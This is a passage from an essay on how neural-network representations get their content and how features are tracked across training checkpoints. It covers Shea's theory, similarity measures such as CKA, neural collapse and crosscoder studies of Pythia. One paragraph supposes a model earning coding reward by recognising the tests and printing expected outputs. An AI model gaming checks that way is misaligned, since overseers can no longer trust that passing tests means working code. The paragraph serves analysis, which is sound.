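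The "stochastic parrots" objection, named after a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues, is that the goal of predicting words concerns only words. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that tracking the world may be a means of predicting words. For example, a model that has to continue a physics textbook would benefit from states that track physical quantities.

This is a plausible reply, but the loss rewards agreement with the text even where the text is false. Suppose that 90% of the passages that raise a certain question give a mistaken answer, and let *p* be the model's probability for that answer. Treating each answer as one token, the average loss is:

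−0.9 log₂ p − 0.1 log₂(1 − p)

If 90% of the training texts that answer a question make the same mistake and the rest give the right answer, a language model's average loss on the answer is 0.47 bits when it gives the mistake a probability of 0.9, and 3.0 bits when it gives it a probability of 0.1. Training therefore pushes the model towards predicting the mistake. The model may still contain a state that tracks the right answer, which would help it predict that an encyclopaedia and a careless forum post will differ.

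Shea's 2018 theory favoured the cylinder in the sonar case, where the task was to identify cylinders, but it counts against content about the world when the task is to predict text. A correlation with other text then explains success most directly, and a correlation with cats helps only because people write about cats. The best reply is that words alone may not explain why a state is useful across passages that describe the same thing in different terms. The content of a plural-noun cluster is probably about words, but if a state helps to predict unfamiliar descriptions of one bridge, the bridge is a serious candidate for its content.

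A further objection is that a model trained only on text has no contact with cats. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing shapes the model's activations. They add an example from Dennis Stampe, in which a barometer represents a coming storm although the storm doesn't cause the reading, because a fall in air pressure causes both. These examples show that a state can represent something it is only indirectly connected to, but they don't determine whether the model's activations represent cats or the writing about cats, which is also part of the causal chain.

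The arrangement of a model's concepts also does not settle what they refer to. Goldstein and Levinstein describe experiments in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of directions in a grid of numbers. The model then named other directions correctly, even in rotated grids where the words did not have their usual directions. This is evidence of an organised set of concepts, but it shows that the same organisation can fit more than one arrangement of the world. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure could fix content only in combination with another condition.

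### Human preferences and checkable answers

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a model's internal vectors could be about things in the world. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat referential grounding, the connection between a state and what it refers to, as central. They argue that causal and historical relations can provide it even for some models trained only on language. They give an important role to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. They also allow that some models achieve grounding in limited domains without such training.

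Human feedback could change what a hidden state represents because it changes what counts as success. An answer about the boiling point of water can match the style of millions of web pages and still get a low rating because it is wrong. If training preserves a state because it helps the model give accurate answers, the state's correlation with the facts partly explains why it was preserved. But raters reward answers they approve of, and when they cannot check an answer, they may rate a pleasing falsehood as highly as the truth. In that case, the feedback is no reason to think that the state represents *true* rather than *acceptable to raters*.

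Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The reward then depends on what the code does when it runs rather than on a rater's opinion. But passing the tests can still be a proxy for working code. If a model earns the reward by recognising the tests and printing the expected results, training may preserve a state that tracks the tests rather than whether the code works. Training on checkable tasks therefore supports attributing content about the world to a state only as far as the check depends on the relevant facts.

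*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what referential grounding achieves if it is not evidence that a model understands language. One answer is that grounding can determine when a state is mistaken, whether or not the model understands anything. Mollo and Millière take no position on understanding.

### One cluster with two uses

Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model for a particular purpose, can change how the model uses a cluster that formed in pretraining. Suppose one such cluster is active on passages that describe chest pain, where it helps the model predict words such as "hospital", and that its content is *this passage describes chest pain*. A health service then fine-tunes the model to answer patients' messages, and doctors reward it for recommending an ambulance when the patient needs one. This fine-tuning changes only the later layers, so the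 same messages still activate the cluster, but its activation now leads the model to recommend an ambulance.

The theories disagree about what the cluster represents after the change. They also disagree about what it represents if a storage fault, rather than training, happens to alter the weights in exactly the same way.

| What fixes the content | After fine-tuning | After the storage fault |
|---|---|---|
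| The training that formed the cluster | the passage describes chest pain | the passage describes chest pain |
| The latest training to preserve its use | the patient needs an ambulance | the passage describes chest pain |
| Its present use | the patient needs an ambulance | the patient needs an ambulance |

Suppose 100 messages activate the cluster in the first month. Of these, 96 describe chest pain, and 30 of the 96 come from patients who need an ambulance. Four of these activations are errors if the cluster still has its old content, chest pain, and 70 are errors if it has the new content, needing an ambulance. The activations and the model's replies are the same either way. A cluster with 70 false alarms could still be worth keeping, because missing a heart attack is much worse than sending an ambulance to someone with a pulled muscle.

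Shea argues that a theory of content should consider both what produces a state and what the system does with it. In his sonar and NETtalk examples, one course of training shaped both. Here, pretraining explains why descriptions of chest pain activate the cluster, and fine-tuning explains why the cluster leads to a recommendation. The case for the new content is strongest when explaining why fine-tuning linked the cluster to that recommendation, while the old content better explains which messages activate it.

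Fine-tuning also takes many small steps, and there may be no step at which the new content replaces the old. The old use may continue alongside the new one. If someone asks the fine-tuned model to continue a novel in which a character clutches his chest, the cluster may still help predict "hospital", although no patient needs an ambulance. One could say that the activation is correct for the part of the network that predicts the story and mistaken for the part that recommends ambulances. The cluster would then have two contents at once, each tied to a different use.

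## What makes it the same cluster after a training update?

The chest-pain example took it for granted that fine-tuning left the same cluster in place. That was easy to accept because only the later layers changed. An ordinary training update changes the weights in every layer, so the points in a hidden layer's activation space all move a little, and some samples may leave one cluster for another. A researcher who compares two checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments in training, needs some way to decide which later cluster, if any, is the earlier one. There are at least five possible criteria:

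- **Position:** the later cluster lies in the same place in activation space.
- **Membership:** it contains the same samples.
- **Downstream role:** it has the same effect on the next layer.
- **Content:** it represents the same property.
- **Descent:** an unbroken series of small changes connects it with the earlier cluster.

After a single small update the five usually agree. Over a longer stretch of training they can come apart.

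### Rotated layers and new outgoing weights

Suppose a layer has two units and a cluster has its centre at (2, 0). A unit in the next layer has weights of 3 and 1, so it receives 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6 from the centre. Over many small updates, training rotates the layer's activations by 90 degrees, which moves each point (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), and changes the next unit's weights to −1 and 3. The centre is now at (0, 2), and the next unit still receives −1 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 6. The new weights compensate in the same way for every other point, so the cluster has the same members in a new position and the network gives the same outputs.

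A layer whose units can't have negative activations doesn't allow every rotation, but any ordinary layer allows the two units to be exchanged, which also takes (2, 0) to (0, 2). Position along the original axes is therefore a poor criterion for identifying the same cluster unless the two checkpoints are close together.

Conversely, a training update can leave the hidden layer as it was but change the next unit's weights from 3 and 1 to −3 and 1. The unit then receives −6 from the centre instead of 6. The cluster has kept its position and its members, but its effect has reversed. Someone who identifies clusters by their downstream role has to say that the old cluster no longer exists, even though every sample still produces the same hidden activation.

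### Splits and gradual replacement

Membership survives rotation, and one can measure it by dividing the number of shared members by the number of all members:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose cluster A contains samples 1 to 10. At the next checkpoint, samples 1 to 6 form a cluster with 11 and 12, while samples 7 to 10 form another with 13. The first cluster's overlap with A is 6/12, or 0.50, and the second's is 4/11, or 0.36. A cannot be identical to both, because they are different from each other. If we match A to the cluster with the largest overlap, we get the first, but if we also require an overlap above 0.50, we get neither. The second might be the better match by the other criteria, for example if it lies where A did and still leads to the same output. We could also say that A has split and that neither successor is A. This loses no information about which samples went where,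 but it means that even a modest rearrangement ends a cluster's existence.

Small changes in membership can also add up. In the imaginary network that sorts photographs by whether the animal can fly, suppose the bird cluster starts with ten photographs of birds. At each update, one bird photograph moves to another cluster and a bat photograph replaces it, while the centre and the outgoing weights stay the same. Successive versions of the cluster overlap by 9/11, or 0.82, but after ten updates no bird photographs remain. By Shea's rule, the content has probably changed from *bird* to *bat*, perhaps passing through *flying vertebrate*.

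| Change | Position | Membership | Downstream role | Content | Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation with compensation | different | same | same | same | same |
| New outgoing weights | same | same | different | disputed | same |
| Bats replace birds | same | different | same | different | same |

Descent is a less stable criterion than its result of "same" in all three rows suggests. It needs one of the other criteria to define a small change, and the result can depend on how often the researcher saves a checkpoint. Suppose a cluster continues as long as the overlap between successive checkpoints is at least 0.5. With a checkpoint every three updates, the overlap is 7/13, or 0.54, and the bird cluster continues. With a checkpoint every four updates, the overlap is 6/14, or 0.43, and the cluster has ended under the same rule. Descent can also branch. If two teams fine-tune copies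 of one network, a cluster in the original has a descendant in each copy, and the two descendants may grow quite different.

### Saying that a content has changed

A cluster's content can change from *bird* to *bat* only if the same cluster has first one content and then the other. Words can change meaning in this way. The English word "nice" once meant "foolish", and we count it as the same word because we identify it by its form and history, not its meaning. If representing birds is part of what makes a cluster the one it is, then its content cannot change to *bat*, and we should say that a bird cluster disappeared and a bat cluster appeared.

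It is difficult to track a cluster across training updates with any method that uses samples and contents to pick out clusters. Shea's restriction to correctly classified samples means that a cluster's membership can change even when no hidden activation does. Suppose ten samples produce activations in one region, and the network misclassifies two of them until an update to the output weights corrects the mistake. The cluster then grows from eight members to ten. Shea would also let content influence mergers, which causes similar trouble. If an interpreter merges two neighbouring clusters at one checkpoint because *bird* is a simple content, and separates them at the next because *songbird* and *gull* now seem better, the reported change in content comes partly from a change in the interpreter's decisions.

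Shea's view that one can describe a cluster in internal terms once one has found it suggests a partial solution. The researcher can use samples and contents to choose a cluster at the first checkpoint, then track it by a rule that uses neither contents nor correct answers, such as overlap on a fixed set of samples that includes the misclassified ones. The researcher then applies the theory of content separately at each checkpoint. The solution is only partial because contents still influence the choice of which cluster to track.

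### Churchland against Fodor and Lepore

Two checkpoints are two networks with a shared training history. The problem of deciding whether they contain the same cluster also arises, in a more general form, for networks trained separately. In that case, a cluster can't be traced from one network to the other through training, and the axes of one layer have no obvious counterparts in the other.

Philosophers argued about this general problem in the 1990s. Paul Churchland had proposed a "state-space semantics", in which a point's position in activation space gives its content and nearby points have similar contents. In 1992 Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked when two people's spaces count as the same space. They argued that the spaces must at least have the same dimensions, and that these must be dimensions of meaning, such as hardness or colour. A theory that explains sameness of content by position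 would then also have to explain what makes two dimensions the same in content.

Churchland's 1998 version, as Shea describes it, no longer depends on what the axes mean. A point gets its content from its position relative to other contentful points and from its causal connections with the environment. Churchland also thought two networks could have similar but not identical contents.

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that similarity cannot replace identity. The sentence "Nixon is dead" is true if Nixon is dead, but not if he is in a similar condition, such as a coma on his deathbed. Someone who wants a diamond may not want a zircon, however similar the two are. Things are always similar in some respect, and explanations of what people do depend on which respect. Also, if one thing is similar to a second and the second to a third, the first need not be similar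 to the third. In their example, cats resemble leopards in being felines, and leopards resemble explosions in being dangerous, but "cat" shares no part of its meaning with a sentence about an explosion. Likewise, the overlap of 0.82 between successive bird clusters doesn't guarantee the same overlap between the first cluster and the last.

Their second objection was that Churchland had confused dimensions of meaning with the dimensions of a neural space, which correspond to neurons. Suppose one person's concept of a rock involves only hardness, colour and weight. Another person agrees about all three but also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, yet their concepts of a rock are hardly the same. Fodor and Lepore make a similar point about the function of a group of neurons, which depends on what else the group is connected to.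 A group that triggers flight in a small brain may not do so inside a larger one, even if the connections within the group are the same.

Shea answers the objection about dimensions by denying that individual hidden units have contents. A layer with three units and a layer with ten can sort the same samples into the same clusters, and on his theory these clusters can have the same contents. He also points out that someone who believes in similar contents can still accept that identical contents are possible. Two networks with the same design and starting weights, trained on the same samples in the same order, would match perfectly.

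These replies succeed against the claim that networks of different sizes can't share contents. Shea still agrees with Fodor and Lepore on the more basic point that similarity of content makes no sense without identity of content. He can account for identity because, on his theory, a cluster's content comes from its samples and does not include its relations to other clusters. This would be harder for a theorist who held that content consists entirely of those relations, since two networks almost never have exactly the same ones.

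### The colour networks

Churchland based his 1998 version on a method that Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, designed to answer Fodor and Lepore's original challenge. It compares distances instead of axes. The researcher gives the same *m* samples to networks X and Y, records the hidden activations, and calculates the distance between every pair of samples in each network:

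d_X(i, j) = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ and d_Y(i, j) = ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖

This produces two lists of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances, and the score is the correlation between the lists. Rotating, reflecting or shifting a layer leaves its distances unchanged, and multiplying all the distances by one number does not affect the correlation. The layers can have different numbers of units.

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on their colour networks, which sorted samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. The first encoding gave the light reflected at 12 wavelengths as 12 numbers between 0 and 1, the second gave these measurements in binary, and the third spread each measurement over several units. The fourth was only a serial number from 001 to 627, but it carried some information about colour because the first 115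 samples were red, the next 120 were yellow, and so on. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units, starting from different random weights.

Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87, and networks with different encodings had correlations above 0.8 as long as neither used serial numbers. The second result is less striking than it seems, because the inputs were already similar. Input distances had a correlation of nearly 1 between the first and third encodings, and about 0.6 between the binary encoding and each of these. The serial numbers were almost uncorrelated with the other inputs, and networks trained on them agreed less with the others.

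A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten and used either the full set of 61 light readings or serial numbers as input. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the others, the hidden distances in networks of different sizes had an average correlation of 0.934 for each encoding, although they correlated with the input distances at only 0.232 for the light readings and 0.333 for the serial numbers. But the correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely reason. In a longer article in 2000, which Shea describes, they compared the rank order of the distances and reported high agreement among all networks with at least three hidden units.

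The 1998 results are good evidence that layer size makes little difference on this task, but weaker evidence that networks with different "senses" arrive at the same arrangement. On some tasks, networks arrive at different arrangements. Shea mentions that networks Michael Dawson and colleagues trained on a single task arranged their hidden activations quite differently from one another, and Townsend, who extended Laakso and Cottrell's method, found such variation in the face networks.

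### Why the score is not a test of shared content

Shea thinks a high score is sufficient for shared content if both networks form clusters and were trained to give the same outputs for the same samples. The networks then have the same clusters in the same arrangement, and nothing could give those clusters different contents. He does not think a high score is necessary, because clusters with the same contents may be arranged differently.

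The arrangement of clusters can have a large effect on the correlation. Suppose one network places its red, yellow and green clusters at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 3 and 1. With one sample from each cluster, the red–yellow, red–green and yellow–green distances are 1, 3 and 2 in the first network and 3, 1 and 2 in the second. The correlation between these distances is −1, the lowest possible, although both networks separate the three colours perfectly. If each cluster contains many tightly packed samples, the short distances within clusters raise the correlation to about 0.33. The correlation of 0.3 between light readings and serial numbers is therefore compatible with identical grouping of the samples.

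Even the claim of sufficiency holds strictly only for a perfect correlation. The 627 colour samples have 196,251 pairwise distances. If the ten samples in a cluster moved, only 6,215 of these distances (3.2%) could change. The overall correlation could therefore stay high even if the one cluster a researcher cared about broke up.

### Distances, rotations and kernels

Neuroscientists use a method similar to Laakso and Cottrell's. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* for comparing brain recordings with computer models without first matching the model's units to recorded cells. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that researchers can compare tables of distances across animals and models because the tables leave out the roles of individual neurons. For the same reason, a table cannot show which units carry a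 cluster.

A more direct method is to rotate one layer until it fits the other as well as possible. Let each row of the tables *X* and *Y* hold one sample's activations, after subtracting each unit's average. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment looks for the rotation or reflection *Q* that minimises the remaining difference:

min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖²

Alignment reduces the difference to zero in the rotated layer with its centre at (0, 2). The position criterion therefore works after alignment, because a researcher can rotate the earlier centre by *Q* and measure its distance from the later one. The cluster's members also influence *Q*, so if they move, the best rotation may spread part of their movement over the other samples. Fitting *Q* without them avoids this.

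According to The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, an essay on measures of likeness between brains and models, the standard measure in machine learning is now linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced it for comparing networks in 2019. With *X* and *Y* as before, the formula is:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator sums the squared covariances between each unit in one layer and each unit in the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Like the correlation of distances, CKA does not change under rotation, reflection or overall scaling. In Kornblith and colleagues' tests on image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, CKA nearly always matched each layer with its counterpart, which several older measures failed to do.

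CKA can nevertheless fall when the network still computes the same function, for example when a hidden unit is rescaled and its outgoing weights are adjusted to compensate. If a layer has two uncorrelated units with equal variance, multiplying one unit's activations by ten gives a CKA of 101 / (√2 × √10,001), or 0.71, between the old layer and the new one. CKA can also stay close to 1 when the function changes. Suppose one unit's variance is a hundred times another's, but the next layer uses only the second unit. Deleting that second unit destroys the output, yet CKA stays above 0.9999.

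Researchers have found both faults in real networks. Frances Ding and colleagues showed in 2021 that CKA barely responds to the loss of low-variance directions that a probe needs, and that Procrustes alignment did comparatively well across their tests. MohammadReza Davari and colleagues showed that moving a subset of the points can greatly lower CKA without making the classes harder to separate. In 2024 Alex Murphy and colleagues drew attention to a third fault. The usual way of calculating CKA gives high scores even to unrelated data when a layer has many more units than there are samples.

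One response is to make the measure less sensitive to exact distances. Lin and Kriegeskorte propose comparing layers mainly by which activations are neighbours in *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (2024). In an extreme version, every distance below some limit counts as 0 and every other distance as 1. The two invented colour networks would then match perfectly, because the same samples are close together in both. This is closer to what someone studying clusters wants to know, but the researcher has to choose the limit.

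None of these measures shows which property a layer responds to. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how researchers have drawn wrong conclusions about mechanism from comparisons of distances. For example, one network might group photographs of animals by body shape and another by background. If animals with similar bodies tend to live in similar places, the two tables of distances will resemble each other, and the score may be high even though the networks rely on different features. This is the problem of proxies again, and the remedy is again to test both networks on photographs in which shape and background vary independently.

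### Matching one feature at a time

A score for a whole layer does not say which cluster, unit or direction in one network corresponds to which in another. To find out, researchers match them individually. For two directions *d* and *e* in the same activation space, they can use the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(d, e) = (d · e) / (‖d‖ × ‖e‖)

This works for autoencoders trained on one layer, and perhaps for neighbouring checkpoints, but a rotation of the layer can reduce the cosine to zero. Between separate networks, researchers usually record each feature's activations on the same samples and calculate the correlation *r*ᵢⱼ between feature *i* in one network and feature *j* in the other. A standard algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing π that gives the highest total:

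Σ rᵢ,π(ᵢ)

In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues applied such matching to the units of separately trained image classifiers. Many units had a good match in the other network, but some had none, and some groups of units in one network seemed to correspond to groups in the other.

One-to-one matching ignores such groups, and it can give strange results when a cluster splits. Cluster A's ten samples divided between a successor with an overlap of 0.50 and another with an overlap of 0.36. If samples 11 and 12, which joined the first successor, used to form a small cluster B, then B has an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25, with the first successor and none with the second. Pairing A with the first and B with the second gives a total of 0.50, while pairing A with the second and B with the first gives 0.61. The algorithm therefore pairs A with the successor that contains fewer of its members. Without B, it would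 have chosen the other one, even though A and its two successors would be the same.

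## What happens to clusters and features in the course of training?

Researchers have used several of these matching methods to follow representations through real training runs. The clearest results about clusters come from image classifiers, where every training image has one label. In language models, researchers have mostly followed directions in activation space, which they find with sparse autoencoders or probes.

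### Neural collapse

In 2020 Vardan Papyan and colleagues described what happens when a classifier keeps training after it already labels every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for images with the same label draw together until they almost form a single point, an effect they named neural collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tracked it with this measure:

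NC1 = (1/C) × Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W describes how activations vary around their class average, and Σ_B describes how the class averages vary around the overall average. The symbol † marks a kind of inverse, so the formula in effect divides the variation within classes by the variation between them, and Tr sums the results. With one hidden unit and two classes whose averages are −1 and 1, a variance of 0.04 within each class gives an NC1 of 0.02. If that variance falls to 0.0004, NC1 falls to 0.0002.

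The class averages also spread out evenly, with any two ending up separated by the same angle when measured from the overall average (about 96 degrees for ten classes). A fully collapsed layer would therefore place cats no closer to dogs than to trucks, so it would lack the structural resemblance that O'Brien and Opie look for.

Several mathematical explanations of collapse ignore the images and treat the last-layer activations as numbers that training can set freely, so that only the labels matter. Researchers disagree about whether new images join the collapsed clusters, as Shea's account of generalisation would require. Tomer Galanti and colleagues reported in 2021 that collapse carries over to test images, while Like Hui and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it occurs only on the training set.

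### Training with the wrong number of labels

Yang and colleagues suspected that the images still mattered, so they changed the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the coarse version, they merged the classes into five pairs without regard to meaning, so that aeroplanes and dogs shared a label. They then trained the classifier ResNet-18 on these five labels. After 20, 120, 240 and 350 passes through the data, they calculated the average squared distance between the activations of every two original classes.

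Early in training, the photographs' activations clustered by original class, although the labels did not distinguish aeroplanes from dogs. Later they formed five clusters, as neural collapse predicts. But each of the five still contained two subclusters, one for each original class, even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

To find out how much of the original classification remained, the team projected the activations onto a plane and used a standard algorithm to split each of the five clusters in two. They then trained a linear classifier on the ten groups. It classified more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly by their original labels, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. The team had to specify the number of groups and chose the best pairing of groups with classes, but choosing the pairing could not produce such a high score by luck.

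In the opposite experiment, they split each class at random into two, making 20 labels. Nothing in the photographs distinguishes the two halves of a class, so the network can separate them only by memorising individual images. The activations first moved towards ten clusters and only later separated according to the 20 labels. Even at the end of training, the two halves of an original class were closer to each other than to other classes.

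Meaningful labels produced less separation. When the team trained ResNet-18 on the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, but both were separate from buses and trains. The subclusters also depend on the network's design, since they appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG.

These results concern the vehicle and the kinds of image that activate it. Shea's rule would have to assign the merged cluster the disjunctive content *aeroplane or dog*, which he excludes. Its subclusters are candidates for the more natural contents *aeroplane* and *dog*. But the network had to give both the same output, so the difference between them was of no use in the output layer, and a theory that ties content to use would not assign them different contents. The experiment also does not separate aeroplanes from proxies such as blue sky.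 Yang and colleagues did not carry a label or probe from one stage of training to the next. However, someone who named ten clusters early in training would later find that "aeroplane" was true of only half a cluster, unless they cut the tree of clusters lower.

### Autoencoders carried from checkpoint to checkpoint

Many studies of language models during training use Pythia, a family of models with 154 published checkpoints for each size, from the random starting weights (step 0) to step 143,000. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a series of sparse autoencoders on the fourth layer of Pythia-410M. Each autoencoder started from the weights of the one for the previous checkpoint, which cut the training it needed by more than 95%. They treated each feature as the successor of the feature with the same number in the previous autoencoder.

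They justify this by showing that a single training step can change an activation only slightly:

‖x(t) − x(t − 1)‖ ≤ ηLG

Here η is the learning rate, G is an upper limit on the size of the gradient, and L limits how strongly activations respond to a change in the weights. But later Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the total change between them can be up to 1,000 times as large if the learning rate stays the same.

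Xu and colleagues inspected a random sample of 256 features and described three patterns:

- **Maintaining:** a feature for one token, such as "century", exists at the start and stays the same.
- **Shifting:** a feature moves from one token to another, or to a broader concept.
- **Grouping:** a feature begins with unrelated inputs and comes to respond to one token or concept.

When a feature shifts, a persisting vehicle may have changed what it responds to, or the autoencoder may have dropped one feature and reused its number for another. In either case, the method records a single feature that has shifted.

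To measure how a feature forms, the researchers took the 25 tokens in context that activated it most at the final checkpoint and examined their activations at earlier checkpoints. The score at each checkpoint is the average cosine similarity among these 25 activations, minus the average for randomly chosen ones. For most features, the score rose gradually. It started high for single-token features and low for concept features. Choosing the examples by their activations at the final checkpoint makes a rise more likely, but doesn't make it more likely to be gradual.

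The direction of a feature (its vehicle) often kept changing after the set of inputs that activated it had largely settled. This suggests that a verbal label for a feature can stay accurate after a probe fitted earlier in training has stopped working, though Xu and colleagues assigned the labels by hand and acknowledge that this was subjective.

### How a crosscoder works

A crosscoder avoids matching features after the fact by learning one set of features for several checkpoints at once. It works as follows:

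1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activation *a*^θ(*x*) that token *x* produces at each checkpoint θ.
2. Multiply each checkpoint's activation by its own encoder weights and add up the results. After a non-linear step σ, this gives one list of feature activations for all the checkpoints: f(x) = σ(Σ_θ W^θ a^θ(x) + b).
3. Use this shared list to reconstruct each checkpoint's activation separately. Feature *i* has its own direction *d*ᵢ^θ at each checkpoint, and the reconstruction is â^θ(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ^θ + b^θ.
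4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active features:

Σ_θ ‖a^θ(x) − â^θ(x)‖² + λ Σ_θ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ^θ‖)

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Ω sets its shape. Because the penalty is larger for longer directions, a feature's direction tends to shrink at checkpoints where the feature does not help with reconstruction. The length of *d*ᵢ^θ therefore measures how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint θ.

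A crosscoder could describe the cluster that a rotation moved from (2, 0) to (0, 2) with a single feature. The feature would have an activation of 1 on the cluster's members, and its direction would be (2, 0) at the first checkpoint and (0, 2) at the second. The two directions have the same length, so the feature is equally strong at both checkpoints, and the right angle between the directions shows the rotation.

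Because the list of activations is shared, a crosscoder identifies a feature by the pattern of inputs that activate it. If bats gradually replace birds in one cluster, the crosscoder has to represent the change as a bird feature that fades and a bat feature that grows. It can record when a vehicle moves, strengthens or weakens, but not that the same vehicle has changed its content.

### When features appear, turn and vanish

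In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied crosscoders to one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, across 32 checkpoints. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features. Some features existed at random initialisation, dropped and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked in strength at various later times.

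Most features also turned sharply around step 1,000, to directions nearly at right angles to their earlier ones, and rotated more slowly afterwards. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes an early change in another part of the Pythia models, the weights that turn the last layer's activations into predictions. The main directions of those weights moved most between steps 128 and 512 and then stabilised.

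Once formed, most of the new features were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. Ge and colleagues chose many early checkpoints, so even a feature that appeared at step 1,000 and lasted until the end would be present in only 21 of the 32, or 66%.

Complex features tended to appear later, but the correlation between a feature's complexity and when it was strongest was only 0.31. Features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

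The team also estimated which features helped Pythia-160M predict "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns appeared before features for the end of a phrase such as "near the desk", and several features were each the largest contributor at some point in training. The same ability can therefore depend on different vehicles at different checkpoints.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared three checkpoints at a time in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. For each feature, they estimated how much setting its activation to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total for the three. For example, effects of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 give shares of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

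In Pythia-1B, accuracy on the grammar test rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training text, then stayed level until 286 billion, but the features continued to change. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it mattered almost only at 286 billion. A feature for compound nouns mattered only at 4 billion. A feature for "man" as a word or part of a word had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46, which suggests that it lost its influence and later regained it.

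These shares provide evidence about a feature's role in the output, which the length of a direction alone does not. But they don't show whether the effect is positive or negative. When new outgoing weights changed a cluster's effect from 6 to −6, its role reversed, yet this method would give both checkpoints equal shares. Bayazit and colleagues also caution that their estimates rely on gradients and do not strictly guarantee a causal effect.

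The results from the multilingual model BLOOM come closest here to evidence about distal content. Early in training, many important features were specific to one language. Later, the model relied more on features shared by several languages, especially those in Latin script. One feature responded to words for "boss" in several languages, including "jefe" and "chefe". Dretske's argument would favour the boss as the content if one detector had come to respond to these words one after another. The crosscoder can't establish this, because its shared activations don't show which words the feature responded to at each checkpoint. The common factor might still be a pattern of word use.

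The studies disagree somewhat about how suddenly features appear. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clear thresholds in training time and model size, while Xu and colleagues found mostly gradual formation and Ge and colleagues found both.

### Stable inputs, changing directions

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate autoencoder for each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They then paired features at successive checkpoints by the correlation of their activations on 20,000 tokens, requiring a correlation of at least 0.5.

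About 50 features in each model stayed matched through most of training. By step 1,000, 73% of these were already present in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. Their activation patterns at that step closely resembled the final ones, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. This contrast is partly a result of selection, because the team chose the features for their stable activation patterns. The change in direction agrees with what Xu and Ge found by other methods. Chance differences between autoencoders, like those Paulo and Belrose found, could also make a feature seem to disappear when the model still uses it.

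Removing all 51 persistent features from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 2.5. Removing 49 similarly broad but less persistent features raised the loss by 0.57 nats. The uncertainty ranges for these increases, 0.51–1.26 and 0.27–0.90, overlap. In Pythia-410M, the corresponding increases were 0.52 and 0.14 nats, with clearly separate ranges.

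In another experiment, the team kept the final model and its feature activations but replaced the persistent features' directions with those from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when they removed the features. The old directions therefore no longer worked in the final model, even though much the same inputs still activated the features. A label describing those inputs would probably have remained accurate.

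### Before and after fine-tuning

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version requires only two checkpoints. In 2024 Connor Kissane and colleagues reported that autoencoders trained on a base model's activations usually reconstruct the chat version's activations well too. This suggests that fine-tuning tends to leave most of the base model's directions in place, although good reconstruction does not show that the labels given to those directions still fit.

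Researchers also use crosscoders to look for features that fine-tuning has added. They usually compare the lengths of a feature's directions in the base model and the chat model, and count the feature as new if the first is near zero and the second is large. Julian Minder and colleagues found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that features that pass this test can already be present in the base model.

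They name one of the causes complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, its true strength in a model is *s*, and the crosscoder chooses the length *d* that minimises

(s − d)² + λd

For a feature of strength *s*, the best length is *s* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 2 in the chat model gives a length of 1.5, and a strength of 0.4 in the base model gives zero. The feature therefore looks new in the chat model, although fine-tuning only strengthened it.

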